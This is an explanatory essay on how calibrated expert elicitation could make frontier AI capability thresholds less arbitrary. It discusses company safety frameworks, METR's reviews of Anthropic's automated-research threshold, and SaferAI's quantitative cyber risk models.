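# Using calibrated expert elicitation to set capability thresholds for frontier AI

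## What capability thresholds and expert elicitation are

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Companies that build these models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that link what a model can do to the safeguards the company will apply. Most of these policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards or the company has to make a new decision about it. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining and recording experts' probability judgements. Analysts in nuclear safety, aviation and climate research use it when they have too few data to calculate a probability directly.

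Setting capability thresholds requires expert judgement because there is no record of past cases showing how much an AI model's advice raises the odds that a small group succeeds in making a biological weapon. Companies therefore ask experts in biology, weapons or security, but usually nobody checks how well those experts quantify their own uncertainty. In 1991, the mathematician Roger Cooke set out a way to check this, called the classical model. Analysts test the experts on questions whose answers the analysts already know, score them, and give the better scorers more weight in the final estimate. It is not yet known whether doing this for AI would make capability thresholds, and the risk estimates behind them, less arbitrary.

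### How a capability threshold works

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish their own. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds, and companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining risk tiers by what models can do.

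A capability threshold is a rule that if a model has a certain ability, certain safeguards must be in place. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 8, 2026 has one for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic background. For models that cross this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep safeguards including classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous content) and security controls on the model itself.

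A company can still release a model that crosses a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes two judgements in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The company first decides whether the model has the dangerous ability. If it does, the company then decides whether the safeguards reduce the danger enough to release the model or train it further.

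Many thresholds depend on uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a task that comes from access to an AI model. Suppose 2 in 100 teams of novices would succeed at a laboratory procedure with a search engine and textbooks, and 5 in 100 would succeed if they also had the model. The uplift would be three percentage points. Its size depends on the baseline, meaning the tools the novices have without the model, and companies choose different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, while Google uses a world without generative AI.

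### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that companies and regulators can set limits on.

A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (the elementary steps of computer arithmetic), and its developer takes on extra duties. Training compute is easy to measure and a developer can forecast it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. Better algorithms let developers build dangerous systems with less compute, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out, and a large model may have only harmless abilities. Koessler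 and colleagues would use compute only as a filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability or expected size of harm. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. An AI company could in principle adopt a limit of the same form, such as a maximum number of percentage points by which releasing a model may raise the yearly probability of a cyberattack costing more than a stated amount.

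Capability thresholds fall between the two, and companies use them most because testers can measure capability, whereas analysts have to estimate risk. A tester can give a model a hundred virology problems and count the correct answers. Risk also depends on how many people want to do harm, whether they would use the model, and how well prepared hospitals and police are. Testing the model can't measure these factors, and there is little data from past incidents. Aviation regulators, by contrast, can set a limit per flight-hour because they have long records of flights and understand well how aircraft fail.

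Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, but they are only a stand-in for the harm that people care about. A company that sets one threshold for hacking and another for persuasion, without estimating the risk at each, may unknowingly accept far more danger in one field than in the other. Few readers of companies' safety frameworks could notice this either, because the frameworks often don't state how much risk the company tolerates. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Amazon's framework 0% for expressing its risk tolerance in numbers, and 0% on an easier criterion that allowed a mixture of written scenarios and probabilities.

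The wording of a threshold can also mix capability with risk. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it gives poorly or moderately resourced actors enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is a measure of risk. Testers can find out what the model knows, but somebody must still judge how much harm would follow, and Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

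Koessler and colleagues propose that a company, or preferably a regulator, first state how much risk is too much. Analysts would then build a risk model, which breaks the harmful outcome into steps and quantities whose estimates combine into an overall risk. They would use the model to find the level of capability at which the risk exceeds the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and from then on the company mostly tests for capability. Koessler and colleagues would use the risk estimates to inform the threshold but not to determine it, because they consider the estimates too unreliable. Most of the numbers in such a risk model would have to come from experts.

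### Probability as a judgement

Some probabilities describe frequencies. An insurer who puts the chance of a house fire at one in a thousand has counted houses and fires. Nobody can do this for an event that has never happened, or that will happen once if at all, so an expert who gives such an event a 20 percent chance is reporting how strongly she believes in it. Her number implies that she would be equally happy with a bet that pays if the event happens and a bet that pays the same prize if she draws a red ball from an urn where 20 of the 100 balls are red. Words such as "likely" are a bad substitute for numbers because one person may mean 55 percent and another 90.

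For a quantity, such as a cost or a success rate, the expert gives quantiles. A quantile is the value she thinks the quantity has a given probability of falling below, and the usual three probabilities are 5, 50 and 95 percent. For example, an expert might be asked what share of a group of science students would complete a certain laboratory procedure within a month, working from written instructions. If she answers 4, 15 and 40 percent, she thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the true share is below 4 percent, an even chance that it is below 15 percent, and a 5 percent chance that it is above 40 percent. Her 90 percent range is therefore 4 to 40 percent.

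A single answer of this kind can hardly be wrong, because the expert has allowed for values such as a true share of 45 percent. A series of answers can be tested for calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often things turn out true. Suppose an expert gives a 90 percent range for each of ten questions with known answers. If she is well calibrated, about nine of the ranges should contain the true value. Eight would be no cause for concern, because a perfectly calibrated expert would score eight or fewer about a quarter of the time by chance. She would score six or fewer about once in 80 such tests, and five or fewer about once in 600. An expert who scores five is almost certainly overconfident, meaning that her ranges are too narrow.

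About half of the true answers should also lie above the expert's middle value, the 50 percent quantile, and about half below. If all ten lie below it, she tends to overestimate, even if her ranges are wide enough to contain every answer.

This arithmetic assumes that the ten questions are independent. If the answers all depend on a common cause, such as the state of the economy, one surprise there can push them all the same way and make a sensible expert appear badly calibrated. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) tries to correct for this. Calibration is also not enough by itself, because an expert who answers "between 0 and 100 percent" to every question about a percentage will capture all the true values but provide no information. The classical model therefore combines a measure of calibration, called statistical accuracy, with an information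 score that rises as the expert's ranges get narrower.

### Seed questions, target questions and pooling

Seed questions come from the experts' own field and have answers that the analysts know, or will soon know, but the experts do not. A finished but unpublished trial would be a good source. Target questions are the ones the elicitation is meant to answer, and nobody knows their answers.

Seed questions test how well experts judge their own uncertainty. In *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, a study of foodborne disease, the analysts expected experts to give ranges that contained most of the true values, but not to know the values themselves. A famous specialist who is overconfident can therefore do worse than an expert who is very uncertain and says so.

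Pooling combines the experts' distributions into a single pooled distribution. In the simplest case, the analysts take an average. If one expert puts the chance of an event at 2 percent and another at 20 percent, equal weights give 11 percent. If the first expert gets nine-tenths of the weight based on answers to seed questions, the pooled figure falls to 3.8 percent. The analysts average whole distributions in the same way, value by value, so the pooled distribution is wide when the experts disagree.

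The classical model deliberately preserves disagreement among experts. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a study of treatment for obstetric fistula (a childbirth injury), contrasts it with committees and with the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds after seeing what the others wrote. It describes both alternatives as forcing agreement. That is hard on Delphi, whose organisers can report a split panel, but a committee that publishes a single number does hide how far apart its members were.

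### Two kinds of arbitrariness

A threshold can be arbitrary because the estimate behind it depends on which experts took part. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants estimated the chance that elderly patients, described in short case histories, would die within 30 days. They also answered 14 seed questions, which were used to score their calibration. Only two of the nine, both surgical residents, scored as well calibrated, and together they received 93 percent of the weight. The pooled chance of death ranged across the cases from 20.7 to 62.7 percent with equal weights and from 11.9 to 50.8 percent with performance weights, which gave a lower estimate in every case. These figures show that the choice of weights, including equal weights, can matter a good deal, but they do not prove that the lower estimates were closer to the truth.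 The performance-weighted result still depends largely on two residents, but outsiders can inspect why they received so much weight.

The same dependence is more troubling when the organisation choosing the experts has a stake in the answer. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could exploit the subjectivity of risk estimates to get the results they want.

A threshold can also be arbitrary because somebody has to choose how much risk is acceptable, and measurement can't settle that choice. Among the industries and countries that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, a factor of 100,000. The British limits for transporting dangerous substances are at the lenient end, and the Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels are at the strict end. If such an accident had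 a probability of one in 100 million a year, it would be acceptable under the British limits but not the Swiss ones, even if engineers on both sides agreed on that estimate.

AI companies currently decide what level of risk is acceptable. Those that follow the EU's Code of Practice still set this level themselves, but must do so in advance so that they cannot relax it when a release is near, according to analysts at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that the final decision about acceptable risk calls for public debate, and Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to make it.

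Anthropic's word "significantly" combines an estimate with a value judgment. Experts who have to say whether a model significantly helps a novice build a weapon must give a single answer that reflects both how much likelier success becomes and how much likelier is too much. Seed questions can test how well an expert estimates, but none has a known answer about how much extra risk of a mass-casualty attack a society should accept. A virologist with an excellent score therefore has no special authority on that judgment.

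## How companies decide today that a threshold has been reached

A company usually starts with tests. As long as a model fails most of them, testers can place it below the threshold without much argument. Once the model passes nearly all of them, the tests are saturated and can no longer show how far its abilities extend. Anthropic was in that position in early 2026 with its threshold for AI that automates AI research. On a kernel optimisation test, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup. Anthropic had taken a 300-fold speedup to represent 40 hours of human work, according to the website SmarterX. That February, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in the public log of changes to its safety policy that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

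### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) argues that Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. METR reviewed that case with access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) traces the finding mainly to an internal survey of 16 Anthropic staff.

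The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could be a drop-in replacement for an L4, an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, within three months and with modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven people chose the lowest answer on the form, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The other five gave answers that implied more risk, and Anthropic messaged them directly to clarify. It then reported that these five "had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold" or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

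One of the five had not answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and treated the missing answer as a no. In its original review, METR (2026) called this a significant issue because the accurate tally was fifteen answers below 50 percent and one missing. METR dropped the objection from an updated version, expecting Anthropic to correct the wording.

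The form's design was a bigger problem than the miscount. The result would have been equally unanimous whether all 16 had privately put the chance at 1 percent or at 45 percent. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1 percent or letting people write in any percentage, and it also wanted more respondents and more neutral wording. The survey's title named the safety level that Anthropic hoped to rule in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which may have nudged people towards low answers. Anthropic sent follow-up messages only to people who had given the riskier answers, so the messages could move the result in only one direction. The other eleven might also have made mistakes in their first answers. METR had no reason to think the messages put strong pressure on anyone, though it had seen only summaries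 of them.

METR also doubted that the respondents were calibrated. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had left it sceptical of what people report about their own work. SmarterX noted that the same 16 people reported productivity gains ranging from 30 to 700 percent, with an average of 152 percent. Their jobs may really differ that much, but one would also expect such a wide range if each person measured productivity differently, and the survey provided no way to tell whose estimates deserved more trust.

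If the form had collected probabilities, Anthropic could have compared each person's probability with the outcome by the summer, because the deadline was only three months away. An answer of "below 50 percent" is almost useless for this comparison because it doesn't distinguish someone who meant 45 percent from someone who meant 1 percent.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of science. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the published evidence. It also objected that a model could be dangerous without completely replacing researchers. Progress could still become much faster if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

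### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, described one danger as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of AI progress.

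The two readings differ widely. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worked through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's capability depends on training compute and the quality of its algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that output rises with the square root of labour and improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she guesses, with great uncertainty, that researchers now need a speedup of about tenfold. By that estimate, a company that had only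 doubled its researchers' productivity would be far from the threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, gives two ways to meet its threshold for automated AI research. The first is met if Anthropic's models could substitute for all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, to find it plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and to think it likely that continuing the trend would bring even greater acceleration.

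Doubling here means that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, their combined gain is ninefold. A doubled rate would mean two ninefold gains in one year, or an 81-fold gain. Anthropic compares current progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. These comparisons depend partly on judgements about which past period was free of AI's influence, how to measure capability across model generations, and how much of a speedup would have happened anyway.

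### Whether the pace had doubled

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. The private version, which METR read, was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the company as nevertheless adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Because "less than 2" describes 1.2 as accurately as 1.97, the public could not tell how close to 2 Anthropic's estimate was.

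In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nonetheless leaned towards the view that the models had not. These views are compatible, since someone who puts the chance of a crossing at 20 percent or at 40 percent can lean against it and still find it plausible. But a reader can't tell those two estimates apart from this wording, and neither can anyone who later wants to check how good the judgement was.

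METR then made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, including scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

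That interval covers possible error in each model's score, but it leaves out much of the uncertainty, which comes from the choice of models and statistical assumptions. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumption about how difficulty is distributed among the tasks, and that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

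Including unreleased models also affects the estimate. One of Anthropic's system cards (the documents that accompany its new models) gave an earlier estimate of about 1.7, while METR's was 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the rise to the inclusion of recent internal models. With public models alone, he writes, one could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The baseline could also bias the estimate. If Anthropic happened to progress slowly before late 2025, any later period would look fast by comparison.

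Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

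Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted assessment, read the public one as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Others at METR with more information had leaned the other way about July. The difference comes partly from three months of further progress and partly from the policy, which asks only for a "plausible" link to automation and allows Anthropic to count progress it expects. Strict and lenient readers of this wording could reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

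Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers accelerate. METR accepted the redactions as a condition of access, but said they left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR's judgement is probably better than most, but here too a track record would help. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Forecasts like Greenblatt's are valuable because they can turn out wrong, so a collection of them would show which forecasters to listen to next time.

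### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic used investor filings to announce that it had reached the threshold. When it filed for a stock market listing on October 26, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. In an amendment on November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment on November 10, it declared the threshold met. The company gave its general pace of progress and its expectations for later models as the grounds, not the results of the models it already had.

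A day earlier, the company had published a system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

There is a good argument for deciding by forecast, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has been done, and a company that waits for a clear trend will apply its safeguards late. But the decision now rests on a prediction, and Anthropic did not state in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR said the redactions kept it from communicating some material, including forecasts for future models. Outsiders cannot check the prediction today, and they will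 not be able to score it later without a stated quantity and date.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic benefits from declaring that it has met the threshold. The company made the declaration in the prospectus for a share offering that would be worth about 58 to 64 billion dollars at the prices in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Investors may like to hear that progress is accelerating, but meeting the threshold also brings closer scrutiny and a list of costly security plans.

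### Weapons thresholds and the other companies

In May 2026, Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A threshold it had added in March 2025 covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons. Under the current text, a model crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons with catastrophic potential.

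Anthropic explains that this means a well-resourced team, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, could use the model to design and deploy a weapons agent from start to finish. Without the model, the team would have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists (hundreds, for example). The baseline for this comparison could be a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. The weapons in question could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19.

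Specifying the team and what it has without the model makes the threshold much easier to discuss than the phrase "substantially uplift" alone. Experts must still judge whether a lack of expertise is the team's main barrier, and whether a model that answers a specialist's questions well could also do what the specialist does when an experiment fails. Testers cannot safely check this by having a team build the weapon. They can measure parts of the work, such as planning an experiment or finding an error in a protocol, but experts must infer the rest.

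OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk* compares this scheme with Anthropic's. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches the High level for AI self-improvement when its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. One sign of the Critical level is a generational model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This sign is easier to check than the High definition because doing so is partly a matter of measuring time. But it requires a fivefold speedup where Anthropic requires a doubling, so the two companies could agree on every fact and still declare that a threshold has been reached at very different times.

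Google also has separate thresholds for automating and accelerating machine-learning research. The forecasting company FutureSearch reported that the documentation for Google's Gemini 4 Argon model listed both as "CCL not reached", where CCL stands for critical capability level. A one-line verdict like this doesn't show how close the decision was. Google's weapons threshold depends on expected harm, as the previous section described.

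### What the law asks for

Legislators have largely built on these company policies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, identifies such frameworks as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The law sets no probability at which a risk becomes "material", and a developer may use any method to decide. Large developers must publish their assessment methods and, when they release a new frontier model, summarise the results. A survey like Anthropic's would satisfy these requirements as long as the developer described it honestly.

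The EU's Code of Practice goes further, because companies that sign it promise to estimate both the probability and the severity of each systemic risk. They may express the estimate as a probability distribution, a score or a matrix, and they may use words instead of numbers, such as "moderate", or "unlikely" paired with "high impact". The Code lists expert interviews and panels among the ways of gathering information, but it doesn't require anyone to test the experts or publish how much they disagreed. A numerical risk model, discussed in the next section, is one way to comply.

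One duty in the Code comes close to producing judgements that could be scored. Signatories must estimate when they expect to build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have already reached, and explain the assumptions behind the estimate. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. The European Commission's AI Office receives the frameworks containing these estimates, so within a few years it could compare dated forecasts from several companies with what they built.

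## Turning a threshold into questions experts can answer

Anyone can score a dated forecast of the kind the EU's Code calls for, because it specifies an event and a time. The question "is this model dangerous?" specifies neither, so two experts could agree on every fact about a model and still answer differently because one is picturing a lone teenager using it and the other a well-funded criminal group. Later events would not show which expert was right.

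Experts can do better when a question asks for one quantity, with a unit, a period and a set of conditions. For example, it is hard to estimate how many dollars ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) will cost American firms with fewer than 250 employees in 2027, but everyone who tries is estimating the same quantity.

Most companies' thresholds do not give experts such a quantity. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the industry's cyber thresholds and found undefined words such as "meaningful" and "material", unclear baselines, and uncertainty about whether the user was a novice or an expert. A few companies had come closer. Magic, an AI developer, set its threshold partly at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks for an expert. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework proposed treating a model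 as high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key tasks, but OpenAI later removed that figure.

### From a scenario to a distribution of damage

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has developed a six-step method for turning a vague worry into numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the method, using cyberattacks as an example.

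The analysts first choose a scenario, made up of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Standard lists of each gave 560 combinations, of which SaferAI modelled nine. It favoured attacks that were already common and realistic, so the method may miss attacks that only AI would make possible.

In the second step, the analysts split the scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. If 20 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000, the expected damage is $2 million a year. The analysts usually split the probability of success further, into steps that must all succeed.

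The third step is to estimate every factor for a world without AI, using incident records and case studies, and to have a specialist review the estimates. SaferAI tested one reviewer by secretly changing three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. That is encouraging, but a reviewer who starts from existing estimates may still adjust them too little.

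Fourth, the analysts choose a measurable indicator of what an AI model can do. SaferAI uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and picks ones whose tasks it can rank by difficulty. An uplift study, which compares people working with and without the model, would be closer to what the analysts want to know, but such studies are expensive and their results go out of date when the next model comes out.

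The fifth step links the indicator to the factors. The experts consider about five tasks, from easy to hard, and for each one they estimate each factor's value if that were the hardest task a model could solve. Murray and colleagues take this to mean that the model succeeds at the task more than nine times out of ten and mostly fails at anything harder. Testers can then place a new model on the resulting curve from test results to risk without consulting the experts again. But the curve ends at the hardest task, so it is little help once models saturate the benchmark.

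Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates. In each of many rounds, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. Using one expert per round keeps a pessimist's estimates together. Every expert is equally likely to be picked, so all experts have equal weight.

The result is a distribution for average yearly damage, which a company could use to find the probability that the average exceeds, say, $1 billion. The distribution does not show how much damage varies from year to year. Murray and colleagues expect the method to underestimate total harm when rare disasters account for much of it, and they recommend modelling extreme events separately.

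### Two panels and five puzzles

SaferAI had already tried the fifth step on a single factor in a pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked cybersecurity experts for the probability that a criminal group would succeed at one stage of an attack, creating malicious software. They told the experts that the probability was 25 percent without AI, a figure professional forecasters had supplied in another study. The capability levels were five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking competition tasks. The fastest human team took 7 minutes to solve the easiest and 330 minutes to solve the hardest.

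Eleven of the twenty invited experts accepted, and the organisers divided those who attended into two panels. For each puzzle, the experts had 15 minutes to give an estimate, discuss it within their panel and revise it. Some dropped out or left early, and the researchers excluded two who had misread the question. Only five people's estimates cover all five puzzles, three from the first panel and two from the second. The panels' average final estimates were as follows.

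| Hardest puzzle the model can solve (fastest human time) | First panel | Second panel | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 14 |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 9 |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 25 |
| 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 34 |

The average difference was about 17 percentage points. The first panel thought that many criminal groups have little technical skill and would gain a lot from a model that solves hard puzzles. The second thought that real attacks are messier than the tidy, isolated puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use such a model well. Both panels knew the same test results, so more benchmark scores of the same kind would not have settled the disagreement.

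Discussion did not resolve the disagreement between the panels either. On the fourth puzzle, the gap grew from 18 to 25 points as one member of the first panel moved closer to the others' estimates. If a regulator had set the limit at a 50 percent chance of success, the first panel would have put the capability threshold between the third and fourth puzzles, and the second would have put it beyond the hardest one.

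With so few people, the split could partly be due to chance in who sat on which panel. Participants also asked about details the wording left out: how good the target's defences were, how long the group had, how skilled it was with AI, and whether the model solved the puzzle once or every time. Murray and colleagues noticed that experts were answering with different assumptions. Some experts also felt pushed to raise their estimate with every puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

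### Nine scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presented the full method in December 2025, with models of nine scenarios ranging from simple email fraud to espionage by the most capable states. Human experts estimated only the scenario about ransomware attacks on small firms. It had ten factors and five capability levels, so each of the nine experts had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. Language models simulating experts estimated the other eight.

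In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected damage was higher when attackers had the best AI of late 2025 than when they had none. It rose further if the AI could solve every task in the benchmarks. The main reason for the increase varied by scenario. In some, AI raised the number of attackers, and in others it made attacks more successful or more damaging.

In the other two scenarios, which covered state espionage and ransomware against large firms, the expected damage fell. One reason the simulated experts gave was that current AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from the experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Such ranges lower the average even if the best guess stays the same. SaferAI calculates the average for quantities such as damage by adding the lowest value, four times the best guess and the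 highest value, then dividing by six. With a best guess of 10 and a range of 1 to 100, the average is 23.5. With the same best guess and a range of 5 to 20, it is 10.8, so a reader who saw only the averages would conclude that AI had halved the damage.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot go above 100 percent. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently ignoring it. Another gave the same answer for one factor at every capability level. For the scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts' figures implied a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts' did, in places more than ten times as large.

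Murray and colleagues also checked whether each human expert gave wider ranges for estimates further from the group's average, as one might expect of people who know their colleagues disagree. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This tests consistency rather than calibration, because the whole group could be wrong. The researchers don't recommend basing decisions on the exact numbers, which they published so that critics could point to the particular estimate they reject.

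### Starting from the threshold

Jackson and colleagues propose building a Bayesian network for a threshold. The network is a diagram whose nodes are uncertain variables, each with a few possible states, and whose arrows show which variables influence which. Each node has a table giving the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. In one of their examples, about fraudulent emails, the nodes include how well AI writes and how good the email filters are, both of which influence whether an employee opens a malicious message.

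New evidence about one part of a Bayesian network can update the probabilities throughout it. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a model writes as well as an expert fraudster, and that employees open 30 percent of expert-level messages but 10 percent of others. An employee then has a 16 percent chance of opening a message from the model. If the model passes a test that 90 percent of expert-level models and 20 percent of weaker ones pass, Bayes' rule raises the chance that it writes at expert level to 66 percent. The chance that an employee opens its message rises to 23 percent. Analysts can also work backwards from an outcome to its likely causes, or vary one node to see how much the final risk depends on it.

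SaferAI also runs its calculations on a Bayesian network, so the two proposals share most of their mathematics. SaferAI's network starts from a single attack scenario and a benchmark score, and it doesn't support some kinds of backwards reasoning. Jackson and colleagues would combine many kinds of evidence, including incident data, tests and expert opinion, and keep updating the result. They prefer networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because simulations typically need historical data. That objection barely applies to SaferAI, which draws its simulated values from experts' estimates.

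A more detailed network requires experts to estimate more probabilities. A node with four states, influenced by two nodes with three states each, requires nine sets of probabilities, or 27 independent numbers. Where data are scarce, Jackson and colleagues suggest weighting experts' estimates by how confident the experts are. This could give an overconfident expert more weight than a cautious one who is better calibrated. They also list Cooke's method among the ways to gather expert opinion, and its scores on seed questions would be a safer basis for the weights.

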